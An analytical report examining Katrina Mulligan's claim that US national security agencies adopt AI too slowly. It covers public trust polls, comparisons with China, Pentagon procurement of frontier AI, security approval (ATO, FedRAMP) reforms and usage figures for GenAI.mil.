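# Katrina Mulligan on the speed of government AI adoption and procurement reform

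## Who Mulligan is and why Mulligan says government is too slow

Katrina Mulligan leads national security partnerships at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In interviews and at conferences in 2025 and 2026, she has argued that the US government, especially its national security agencies, adopts AI too slowly. In her view, the country could build the best AI in the world and still lose out to a rival that uses it better.

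Before joining OpenAI, Mulligan spent more than 15 years in government. The Blavatnik School of Government (2025), an Oxford school that hosted her for a talk, lists posts in the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence community, and on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. In 2013 and 2014, while on the council's staff, she managed the government's response to Edward Snowden's leaks. She was later a senior Pentagon official for special operations, then chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, the Secretary of the Army. She moved to OpenAI in early 2024 as its first hire focused on national security. She said in UCLA Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026) that she moved partly because she knew how hard it is to get government moving without an emergency.

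In this argument, *frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, and *adoption* means regular use of AI in an agency's actual work. An agency can buy a licence for every employee without adopting AI in this sense. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, an analysis of Gallup polling, that many employees who have AI tools at work don't use them because they don't see how the tools apply to their jobs. Adoption also varies in depth. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) distinguishes staff who use an assistant to work faster from agencies that automate whole processes or change how they make decisions.

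### The argument

Mulligan set out her argument in full in the UCLA interview in March 2026. She said AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and its effects will come from building it into health care, logistics, defence and science. A country therefore gains little from having the best model if it doesn't use it. She said the US government is "moving slower than industry and far slower than our adversaries", so democracies could reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) first and still "lose the race on adoption".

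The electricity premise is the easiest to accept. Sebastian Mallaby illustrated it in *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, an August 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. A programmer with an AI assistant may write twice as much code, but if the managers who approve it work at the old pace, the whole organisation might speed up by only a tenth. His numbers were hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible and applies at least as well to a ministry as to a bank.

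Mulligan had made the same case in July 2025 on a panel at the Aspen Security Forum (full transcript in *Cracking the Code*, 2025), and she returned to the theme in an August 2026 interview with 3 Takeaways. At Aspen, she also said that people often ask her what the biggest risk from AI is, and that she always answers "keeping on doing things the same way that we've always been doing them".

Tarun Chhabra, who runs national security work at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had just described three contests with China on the same stage: who has the best models, whose models the world uses, and who adopts them. He said the United States could win the first two and still suffer a strategic surprise by adopting too slowly. Mulligan offered her version in support of his. Their agreement shows that the view is common among frontier companies, but it is weak evidence that the view is right, because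 both companies had just won Pentagon contracts.

How much the argument matters depends partly on the size of the American lead. In Defense One's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* (June 2025), Mulligan guessed that the US was "at most a couple of months" ahead of China, down from between six months and a year. The companies' estimates a year later were longer. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from summer 2026, Chhabra put the lead at six to nine months, and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, put it at around six. Even these longer estimates support Mulligan's argument. If China's best models trail by six months, an American agency that needs a year to put a new model into service is using a weaker model than a Chinese agency could be using.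 Vaintrob makes the related point that if AI progress accelerates, a fixed delay becomes a growing gap in capability.

### Whether low trust explains the delay

Mulligan blames the delay on low trust in AI and on private companies having built it without government involvement. She told UCLA Law that trust is "the biggest issue, by far", and put it at around 30% in the United States, compared with more than 70% in China and much of the rest of the world.

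At Aspen she credited the numbers to Edelman, a communications firm that runs an annual survey called the Trust Barometer. According to Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025), the firm asked half of its sample in 28 countries how much they trusted artificial intelligence, on a nine-point scale, and counted the top four points as trust. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reports trust of 72% in China, 32% in the United States and 49% on average. Mulligan therefore reports the gap between the two countries accurately. Her phrase "much of the rest of the world" is loose, since only six of the 28 countries reached 70%.

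A newer poll, Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), covered about 1,000 people online in each of five countries that October. Trust was again 32% in the United States, and 87% in China. (The Defense One article has a different Edelman figure, a fall from 50% to 35% since 2019. It may come from a separate question Edelman asks, about trust in AI companies.)

These polls are of the public, but Mulligan's complaint is about agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) connects the two by listing low public trust among the things that slow federal adoption, alongside thin technical staffing, a risk-averse culture, and procurement and funding problems. A sceptical public will resist prominent uses of AI, especially in services people depend on or in anything punitive. Edelman found fewer than one in five Americans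 comfortable with the government's use of AI, which is probably a better number for Mulligan's purpose than the one she quotes.

But the Pentagon faces the same public as other agencies, and by Vaintrob's count it holds 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. American trust in AI rose by only two points between November 2023 and October 2025. Over roughly the same period, Makridis reports, the share of public-sector employees using AI at least a few times a year rose from 17% to 43%. Public distrust may have slowed that growth somewhat, but it didn't prevent it.

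Using AI may also build trust in it. In four of the five countries Edelman polled, trust was 36 to 45 points higher among people who said AI had helped them understand complex ideas than among those who had noticed no effect. People who already trust AI may be more likely to say it helped them. But if use does build trust, an agency that waits for trust before handing out the tools has the order wrong. Mulligan's advice at Aspen to get the technology to users fits that possibility better than her statement that change "begins with building trust".

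More charitably, she may mean officials' trust, or whether a commander or an analyst believes the tools are safe and effective for government work. That would be directly relevant to adoption, but Edelman's question to the general public doesn't measure it.

### Slower than industry, slower than China

The simple claim that government uses AI less than industry is out of date. When Vaintrob wrote in April 2025, surveys showed that public-sector professionals used AI less than most Americans, and private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to be AI-related. By the last quarter of 2025, according to Makridis, 43% of public-sector employees used AI at least occasionally, against 41% in the private sector. Frequent use was still slightly higher in the private sector, at 25% against 21%. This comparison somewhat favors government because more of its employees work at desks. In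 finance, which is also desk-based, 40% of employees use AI frequently. The public-sector figures also include state and local employees, so they are weak evidence of AI use in a combat command or an intelligence agency.

Counts of federal projects give a better idea of depth. Brookings found that agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, but nearly 60% of those with a stated deployment stage were still pilots or earlier. Five large agencies accounted for over half the total, and some of the growth reflects clearer reporting rules. The government seems to be experimenting widely and finishing less often, which is close to what Mulligan describes. The best public data largely omits the agencies she cares most about, because the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report. Other agencies may leave out national security uses.

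Mulligan's comparison, "far slower than our adversaries", is harder to check. Figures for whole populations support her. Edelman found that 60% of Chinese employees and 37% of American employees use AI at work at least weekly, and the CFR podcast cites a Microsoft ranking that puts the United States 24th in the world for AI usage. There is no comparable figure for armed forces. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies Chinese-language sources, concluded that it is difficult to establish where either military stands on AI, let alone compare them directly.

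Most public evidence on the Chinese military concerns what it wants. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the military's requests for proposals and finds AI projects in every domain, including software to support commanders' decisions, but the requests don't show that these systems work. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, write that the military regards integrating AI as essential to its goals. The most ambitious of these is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century, so the military presumably doesn't think it is ahead today.

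There are structural reasons to expect China to move faster. Beijing gives technology firms subsidies and tax breaks to adapt civilian products for military use, while American defence buying has long "moved at a glacial pace", according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, which summarises work by CSET researchers.

Civilian government offers firmer examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within two months city governments including Beijing's and Shenzhen's had adopted the technology, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. Shenzhen Government Online announced services based on R1 for every agency in the city. That is very quick, but it counts as access under Mulligan's own distinction, because the announcement doesn't show how many officials use the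 services or for what. Xiamen's list of more than 100 AI uses, which CSET has translated, consists of proposals.

China's internet regulator encourages government offices to use AI, but its guide, also translated by CSET, warns them against adopting models indiscriminately and tells lower levels of government to use the same systems as their superiors. Parts of the Chinese state have clearly moved fast, but no one has publicly shown a gap large enough to justify the phrase "far slower."

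### The missing seat at the table

Mulligan also gives a historical reason for government's slowness. She told UCLA Law that AI is the first technology this consequential in American history that the private sector has developed with no direct government involvement, in contrast to electricity, nuclear fission, the internet, the human genome project and GPS. At a Cipher Brief conference that ClearanceJobs covered, she said that policymakers find it harder to understand how fast they need to move when they haven't been involved from the start.

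Most of the list is accurate. The federal government ran the Manhattan Project, and the military built GPS. Electricity is a doubtful example. Thomas Edison's privately financed company opened its generating station in New York in 1882, and the federal government didn't become a major builder and funder of electric power until the 1930s.

A larger difficulty is that early government involvement may do little to speed up adoption. In the same interview, Mulligan said that people who see no need to change how they work keep her up at night. She took comfort in the fact that electricity, the internet and personal computers also had sceptics, until the government "eventually realized they were essential". Two of those three are on her list of technologies in which the government had a stake from early on, yet by her account officials still needed persuading.

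The government is also more involved in examining AI models than it was. At Aspen in 2025, Mulligan said that officials got to look "under the hood" of unreleased models only anecdotally, when people like her and Chhabra arranged it. Chhabra told the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast that by summer 2026 the government itself was testing the safeguards on very capable models meant for general access.

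Mulligan also blames bad timing. She said at Aspen that a presidential transition fell in one of the most critical years of AI development and brought at least six months of churn, after which companies had to restart their conversations with "a whole new cast of characters". This loss of contacts is plausible, and Brookings adds that the workforce cuts of early 2025 may have removed AI specialists whom agencies had just hired. But the new administration kept much of what it inherited, including chief AI officers and the inventories of AI uses, and the number of reported uses rose 69% from 2024 to 2025. The transition probably hurt particular relationships and teams more than overall adoption.

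### The risks of going too fast

Vaintrob shares Mulligan's worry and gives more reasons for it. A government that lags on AI may be unable to respond to crises that AI causes, and may lose the ability to oversee companies that have it. It may also end up adopting AI in a panic after some conspicuous failure. That would be riskier than starting earlier and going steadily, because agencies would cut corners on testing and security at a time when the systems were more powerful and the government had less bargaining power over suppliers.

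Unlike Mulligan at Aspen, Vaintrob gives equal attention to the dangers of haste. Whoever controls the government's AI systems could use them to steer its decisions or access sensitive data. Agencies could use unreliable systems where reliability matters most, and automated military processes might escalate a conflict. Other countries could see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own.

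Mulligan acknowledges these dangers. She told the Aspen audience that she would start with military health care and leave warfighting until there had been more testing. Three months later, someone at the Oxford talk asked what concerned her most. According to *Katrina Mulligan on AI, security, and the race to the future*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, she named mass surveillance, removing humans from decision-making, and weapon development, so her answer does not seem to be "always the same".

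Some agencies may already be adopting AI faster than they are putting safeguards in place. Federal rules require them to document testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as the principal basis for consequential decisions. Brookings found that in 2025 more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of that information. Vaintrob would look for measures that make adoption both quicker and safer, such as hiring technical staff who can test a product before an agency buys it, or letting one agency rely on another's security approval. She thinks it is a mistake to ask whether government should speed up or slow down, because no single policy controls the pace.

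## Buying AI and approving it for use

An agency must complete both acquisition and security approval before it can use a frontier model. In acquisition, the agency decides what it needs, signs a contract and pays. Security approval ends when an official grants an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision that the risk of running the system is acceptable. Different officials control the two processes, so an agency can own a product for months before anyone is allowed to use it. Mulligan has criticised acquisition in some detail but has said much less about security approval, for which OpenAI has made the detailed proposals.

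### Where defence buying falls out of step

An ordinary defence purchase begins with a requirement, a written statement of what the product must do. The office that wants the product then seeks money through a budget cycle that lasts about three years. When the money arrives, contracting staff publish a solicitation based on a detailed statement of work, companies bid, and one wins the contract. Officials then judge the winner by how strictly it follows the statement of work.

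Corin Stone, who led AI initiatives for the intelligence agencies until 2020, explains in *AI and the IC* that an office that fixes its requirements for AI years ahead will receive something obsolete. The budget separates money for research, development, procurement and upkeep, but AI keeps moving back and forth between those stages. Much of the money also expires at the end of the fiscal year, so an office that waits for a better model may lose the funds to buy it. Suppose an office had written a requirement for a chatbot when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. On a three-year cycle, it would have received one in late 2025, when companies were already selling agents that carry out whole tasks.

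Stone doesn't think the rules are foolish. They make officials work out what they want before they spend public money, and they cause few problems with satellites or aircraft, whose requirements should stay stable for years.

Joseph Larson, who runs OpenAI's government business, made a similar complaint in a 2026 speech. According to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Executive*, he said that acquisition policy largely reflects how the government bought military equipment before the Second World War. That history is doubtful, since the Pentagon introduced its multi-year budgeting system in 1961. He makes a better practical point, which is that users and developers need to adjust AI tools together repeatedly, and a fixed statement of work leaves little room for that. Larson also put some of the blame on a lack of computing power, saying that many officials who come to him excited about AI don't have enough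 to run what they want.

### Paying companies to help find the uses

At the Aspen Security Forum, Mulligan criticized how the government sets requirements as well as its speed. In the normal process, she said, the government "figures out its requirements over here in secret" and then tells industry to bring it the product. She argued that with AI, the government doesn't yet know what it needs. "In secret" is an exaggeration, because agencies routinely publish requests for information and hold industry days before they buy, but those consultations refine a need that an office already has in mind.

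She praised the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) for admitting this. She said that with its 2025 contracts, the office was in effect asking companies to "spend some time with you figuring out what we should be doing". Chhabra, on the same stage, agreed that there was "really no other way to do it".

OpenAI received its contract in June 2025. A month later CDAO (2025) announced matching awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which software carries out a series of steps by itself. OpenAI's award is a prototype other transaction agreement, a contract exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary purchases. Such agreements suit exploratory work because the Pentagon can pay for a prototype without specifying the final product.

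The official scope covers prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI described a narrower scope in a statement that The Washington Times quoted, saying it would help the department "identify and prototype" ways to improve its administrative operations. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* also mentions analysis of acquisition data and support for cyber defence.

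The Pentagon committed much less money than the headlines suggested. It obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, which is 1% of the $200 million ceiling. Anthropic and Google got the same amount, according to the notices reproduced by HigherGov and EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). In March 2026 the database entry for OpenAI's agreement, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, still showed about $2 million obligated, and the end date had slipped by a year to June 2027. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* had contrasted the award with big Pentagon technology contracts with huge advertised values and small guarantees, but nine months later the award looked much like those contracts.

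Jack Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that a contract to train Cyber Command staff on AI had paid OpenAI more, at $3.5 million. He also points out that other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. The public record of the CDAO agreement doesn't show what prototypes, if any, it produced. It is too early to call the procurement model a success, though a cheap trial fits what Mulligan said she liked about it.

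### When the seller helps define the need

A company paid to find uses for AI will find them, and it has little reason to report that a rival's model or ordinary software would do the job better. The law on prototype agreements also lets the Pentagon follow a successful prototype with a production contract, without a new competition, if it awarded the original agreement competitively. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competitively awarded. A company that helps choose the problem could therefore end up with a much larger sale.

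The companies also have influence outside their contracts. FedScoop reported that executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir joined an Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201 as lieutenant colonels in June 2025. Chhabra told the Aspen audience that a detachment of this kind would help the Army work out "what are the requirements and what can the capability be".

At Aspen, Mulligan said AI companies have "a better insight into what it should be doing" than the government has. She also said the most transformational uses would come from people in uniform and intelligence officials. She had said the same about "the men and women who serve" a month earlier, according to Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* (2025). These statements are compatible if companies know what the models can do and users know what work needs doing. That is a good reason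 to have engineers work alongside users, but not to let AI companies choose the projects.

Hiring four competitors at once reduces the danger, since the Pentagon can compare their advice, but it still needs people who can judge and remember that advice. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the Defense Department and three other agencies require officials to collect lessons systematically from AI purchases, and all four agreed. Letting sellers help with a $2 million exploration seems reasonable, but if their findings became the requirement for a $200 million purchase, the Pentagon's own users and testers would need to check them first.

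### The national laboratories

Mulligan's main example of fast adoption is OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories, the Energy Department's research centres, some of which maintain the nuclear arsenal. OpenAI announced the partnership at the end of January 2025, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Less than six months later, on 17 July, Mulligan told the Aspen audience that OpenAI had put its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a classified government supercomputer. It had never before deployed them outside its own infrastructure. She hoped the model would help scientists certify each year, without nuclear tests, that the nuclear stockpile works.

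Less than six months passed between announcement and deployment, although the contract may have a different date. ClearanceJobs reported that Mulligan told the Cipher Brief conference such speed was "unheard of in government".

But she also said that OpenAI started with the laboratories because "they were ready". They already had supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists used to running large models. They also answer to the Energy Department, so they didn't have to go through the Pentagon's chain of approvals. The example shows that a well-prepared customer can move in months, but a typical military office has none of these advantages.

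### How security approval works

Federal law requires agencies to protect their information systems, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the Risk Management Framework to show them how. In *Outpaced*, a paper for CSET, Katherine Carroll (2026) follows a program through the framework's seven steps.

| Step | What happens | The failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
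| 0. Prepare | The organisation sets its rules, roles and expectations | Teams working to different standards without knowing it |
| 1. Categorise | The program rates how sensitive its data is | Weak protection for sensitive data |
| 2. Select | The program picks safeguards from a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000 | Gaps that nobody considered |
| 3. Implement | Contractors install the safeguards and gather evidence | Policies that exist only on paper |
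| 4. Assess | An assessor checks the system and the evidence | Suppliers marking their own work |
| 5. Authorise | A senior official accepts the remaining risk and grants the ATO, or refuses | A breach for which nobody is accountable |
| 6. Monitor | The program tracks changes and new weaknesses | An approval that no longer matches the software |

An ATO covers a system's use by particular people for a particular mission. If another unit wants the same software for a different job, it needs another ATO. Officials can reuse earlier assessments, a practice known as reciprocity, but each official still decides whether to accept the risk.

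FedRAMP applies the same idea to unclassified cloud services. It assesses a service once and shares the results, so hundreds of agencies don't have to repeat the work. The assessment protects agencies from providers whose weak security would expose their data.

The Pentagon adds its own impact levels for cloud services. Levels 4 and 5 both cover sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified as secret. Higher levels require stronger separation and tighter controls, to keep a breach in a less sensitive system from spreading. The choice between 4 and 5 depends on whether a system counts as a "national security system", and Carroll notes that commanders tend to think their systems qualify. Many programs choose level 5 even for test environments, because moving to a higher level partway through is so disruptive.

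Classified networks are also cut off from the public internet, which makes them much harder for a foreign intelligence service to reach. An AI company must therefore run its model inside government facilities, as OpenAI did at the laboratories. A system that handles the most closely held intelligence also needs a separate ATO, issued by the intelligence agencies.

### Why approvals take so long

Carroll looked for official figures on how long an ATO takes and found none, either for the whole process or for any step. Her best number comes from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects. The longest timeline was 36 months, and the paper gives no average. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to online portals.

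Her main finding is that a company seeking its first ATO loses most of its time before anyone assesses its product. It must first find an official with the right authority and spare time. No central directory lists these officials, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen. At least one program backed by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, faced a backlog of more than a year. The company must then find out which safeguards that official cares about. Some officials keep their forms on portals that outsiders can't open, and some offices restrict access to blank templates.

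Mulligan's complaint about secret requirements fits this process better than it fits acquisition. Contracts often don't state the requirements either. A 2021 GAO review that Carroll cites found that three of five weapons programs had left cybersecurity requirements out of their contracts at award.

Carroll traces much of the delay to incentives. The official who grants an ATO has to answer for a breach, but until recently nobody was held responsible for delays, so asking for another document is always the safe choice. AI makes this worse, because assessors who don't know the technology may ask for paperwork that makes no sense for a model. Carroll calls the result "compliance theater", in which people complete the checklist without understanding the risk.

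Mulligan's evidence is mostly documents and practitioners' accounts, and she describes her breakdown of time by step as illustrative. The breakdown can show where programs get stuck but not how much time a given reform would save. It also explains why boasts about an "ATO in a day" can be true but misleading, since they usually come from programs that already have an approved platform, automated checks and an official who knows the program.

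Carroll makes five proposals. She would publish each official's area of authority and the most important safeguards, and put compliance documents into a standard, machine-readable format. Once a system has the critical safeguards, automated AI "red teams" would replace the rest of the checklist by continually attacking the system to find weaknesses. AI agents would also retrieve existing assessments for reuse, starting with a trial on low-risk unclassified systems because a collection of every system's weaknesses would be valuable to spies. Finally, an ATO from one military or intelligence official would normally be valid across the services, with exceptions such as nuclear command systems.

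Publishing the rules looks like the best value because it costs little and addresses the stage where newcomers lose the most time. Carroll also rates automatic acceptance as easy for policymakers. That seems optimistic, because the Pentagon has for years encouraged officials to accept each other's work, and many still redo it.

### What OpenAI asked for

Mulligan has said little publicly about this process. *Transforming the enterprise*, AI Accelerator Institute's summary of one of her talks, mentions FedRAMP in a single line, calling it "the compliance hurdle". *Inside OpenAI’s growing business with the federal government*, FedScoop's outline of a June 2025 interview with her, does not mention security approval.

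The company has been more specific. Chris Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, signed a submission to the White House in March 2025 that put FedRAMP approval at 12 to 18 months, against one to three months for commercial customers. It said there was "no clear evidence" that the extra time protected government data any better, but gave no source for the figures. OpenAI asked for:

- a faster FedRAMP path for AI companies that meet set criteria
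- permission for agencies to test tools on real data under commercial security standards, possibly with a temporary FedRAMP waiver
- wider use of other transaction agreements and similar routes, so that agencies can buy from AI labs and "not just their legacy IT providers"
- quicker facility clearances, which companies need for classified work and which can take a year or longer

Some of the suggested criteria for the fast path are sensible, such as a recent outside penetration test with every weakness fixed. Others have little to do with security. One would require a company to have its own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. The ranking measures how capable a model is, not how well its maker protects data, and the requirement would shut out smaller firms that build on other companies' models. Another criterion is a facility clearance, which OpenAI itself says is slow to get.

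The case for the waiver is less clear. OpenAI estimated that the waiver would give agencies new tools about 12 months earlier, and the company accepted continuous monitoring in the meantime. But the approval process exists to protect real government data, so a waiver makes more sense for routine records than for personnel or health files.

Agencies can also issue their own approvals, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*, so FedRAMP was not the only route to government use. Microsoft's versions of OpenAI's models had clearance for the highest classification level months before OpenAI won its CDAO contract, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). OpenAI wanted, in part, a quicker way to sell directly.

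By October, Lehane (2025) was praising FedRAMP's reforms and asking the Pentagon to grant temporary approvals for low-risk AI projects, recognise other agencies' security reviews and replace its overlapping rules with a single framework. Carroll, who has no product to sell, also wants officials to accept each other's reviews, which makes that request easier to trust.

### What has changed

The Pentagon has already moved towards the kind of buying Mulligan wants. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make other transaction agreements and commercial solicitations the default for software, and to prefer a purchasing route under which programs are expected to deliver a usable product within a year. That August, a month after Mulligan spoke at Aspen, the Pentagon ordered an end to the system its Joint Staff had used since 2003 to validate requirements. But faster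 contracts may only shift the delay to the approval stage, because a program with a year to deliver can spend months of it looking for someone to grant an authorization to operate (ATO).

FedRAMP has changed more visibly. In March 2025 it announced 20x, a new process that replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks and continuing evidence of how a service runs. It also created a priority track for AI and put ChatGPT Enterprise first on the list. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform had received authorisation at the Moderate level, the second highest.

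That was 13 months after the launch of 20x, barely shorter than the wait OpenAI had complained about, although FedRAMP was still building the process for part of that time. Each agency must still make its own decision. The government version also lacked some commercial features at first, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. And 20x covers only unclassified cloud services, so it does little for the classified work central to Mulligan's job.

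In September 2025, the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct for military systems, based on automation, critical safeguards and continuous monitoring. Carroll thinks it is too recent to judge, but expects it to help cloud software that fits existing military platforms more than it helps new commercial products.

She sees more promise in section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. It sets mandatory timelines for ATOs, lets programs appeal when an approval stalls, and requires officials to justify delays in writing. The Pentagon must also report to Congress twice a year on its decisions. Of the reforms Carroll reviewed, only this one holds officials accountable for delays, though she isn't sure the Pentagon will enforce it firmly enough to change their behaviour. The section doesn't bind the officials who approve systems for the intelligence agencies,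 so a military tool that uses raw intelligence could meet its new deadline and still have to wait for their approval.

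## Getting staff to use AI and redesigning their work

Once an agency has bought and approved a model, Mulligan recommends what the AI Accelerator Institute's summary of her talk calls a "dual approach". The agency gives ordinary staff general-purpose AI and lets them find uses for it. Meanwhile, its leaders pick three to five core processes and rebuild them around AI, which Mulligan calls workflow redesign.

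### The two-part method

The first part rests on the idea that people know which bits of their own jobs are tedious, and that nobody learns what a model can do from a briefing. Mulligan told the Aspen Security Forum that "you don't get fit by reading about working out". Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's government sales, used almost the same sentence in an interview with MeriTalk, so this is the company's pitch as well as her own view.

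Millon said OpenAI had analysed more than a million business deployments and found that executives' own use of AI was by far the best predictor of adoption. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that staff will start using ChatGPT when an executive does, because executives who are keen on AI may run organisations whose work suits it.

Redesigning work is more ambitious than getting staff to use AI. A chatbot can help an analyst write a paragraph faster, but redesigning the work would also mean questioning why five people have to review it. ClearanceJobs reported that Mulligan told the Cipher Brief conference that chat was only "the tip of the spear" and that agencies should find "the three to five processes that define your mission". At Aspen, she also said she wanted custom models trained on government data for jobs that have no commercial market.

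This is why she thinks small pilots are no longer enough. A pilot usually speeds up one step for a few volunteers, while the approvals around it continue at the old pace, as in Mallaby's example. But a pilot does let an agency find out that a tool doesn't work before spending much money on it.

She also wants "mission owners", not just the IT department, to control the work. An IT department can install a model, but it can't remove a signature requirement or change what a commander asks for. The department still has a large role, because Millon recommends small teams of people who know the existing databases and "where all the data sits", and many of them work in IT.

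Beutler (2026), a colleague of Mulligan's, points to a gap in the method. In *Architecting AI-Native Organizations*, a talk based on OpenAI's largest business customers, he argues that most companies are stuck between giving everyone tools and running a handful of projects led from the top. He wants more automation of team and department work that is too small to be one of the leadership's five processes and too complicated for one employee with a chatbot.

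Training is supposed to connect getting staff to use AI with redesigning their work. Mulligan said OpenAI was creating custom courses for the national security community so that officials could see the risks and opportunities first-hand. Millon adds that agencies need to say plainly what they allow, because general warnings about responsible AI have left some staff unsure whether they may use it even to summarise a document. Many agencies have few resources for training, according to Fortune (2026).

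### What happened when the Pentagon opened access

In July 2025 Mulligan complained that AI wasn't available at every Pentagon workstation. Five months later the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to more than 3 million service members, civilians and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. That was about two months later than Kelley and Konkel (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*. Claude is missing because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on its use.

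GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users within two months, according to a Pentagon official cited in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million by the start of July. All of that growth came before OpenAI's product arrived.

The official starting figure probably overstates the growth. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) that the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025. His deputy James Mazol gives the same number for the start of the Trump administration, eleven months earlier. But about 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, an older military chatbot, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. If the 80,000 were regular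 users and the 700,000 include everyone who ever tried NIPRGPT, the growth should be measured from 700,000 to 1.7 million.

Michael also said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", which can't be right. That same month, according to AFCEA, Defense Secretary Hegseth put the totals at 1.3 million users and 77 million prompts over half a year, or about 59 prompts per user. That is two or three a week.

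Mazol gave a more useful number in September, when he said about half a million people were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). This is the closest thing to a measure of adoption in Mulligan's sense. It is about one in six of the workforce, not far below the 21% of public employees whom Makridis found using AI frequently in late 2025, even though the Pentagon employs many people, such as mechanics, who probably have less use for it in their jobs.

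Mazol put the total at 1.7 million, but within days Graham (2026) reported a higher number in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol's total had barely changed since early July, so it was probably out of date.

Not all staff chose to use the platform. Hegseth told practically everyone to use it, and the Navy made it mandatory for its users. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that staff were "pressurized to use it", as workforce cuts left them with fewer colleagues and the war with Iran gave them more work.

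Training lagged behind use. By June, 50,000 people had signed up, only about 3% of the users Michael counted, and there was a waiting list. Most people were learning by using AI, as Mulligan recommends, but without much of the teaching she would combine with it.

The second half of Mulligan's method, redesigning the work itself, has barely begun. Staff built 100,000 agents in about two weeks in April, but an agent that fills in a travel form doesn't change the travel process. A Pentagon task force has started streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was looking at how to map "agentic workflows". He was also worried that the department didn't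 have enough computing power to put AI into everything.

### Whether access saves time

The Pentagon's evidence consists of anecdotes. Michael described a report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time and took five with AI. Glassman said a short-handed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years, but didn't say which report. He told DefenseScoop that there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, any more than there were when PCs replaced typewriters. He has a point about the whole department, but a few teams could easily log their hours on the same annual report before and after they start using AI.

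OpenAI's numbers are a little firmer. The company says Pennsylvania state employees in a pilot saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks, according to insideHPC's *OpenAI Wins $200M Contract Targeting Defense Department Efficiency* (2025). The employees estimated this themselves. Millon also said that the Department of Health and Human Services was saving "tens of thousands of hours" with ChatGPT. The department has tens of thousands of employees, so that might be only an hour or two each.

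Two British evaluations from 2025 come closer to an independent test. The Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own smaller trial and found no robust evidence that saving time had made staff more productive, although it had collected little data on this.

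Analysts see the same pattern across the American economy. Fortune reports that AI saves workers up to an hour a day but productivity gains are "modest to none", which the analysts attribute to low adoption. Mulligan would probably say that small savings disappear when the surrounding process stays the same. That may well be true, but people may also overestimate how much time AI saves them, and redesigning the process wouldn't fix that.

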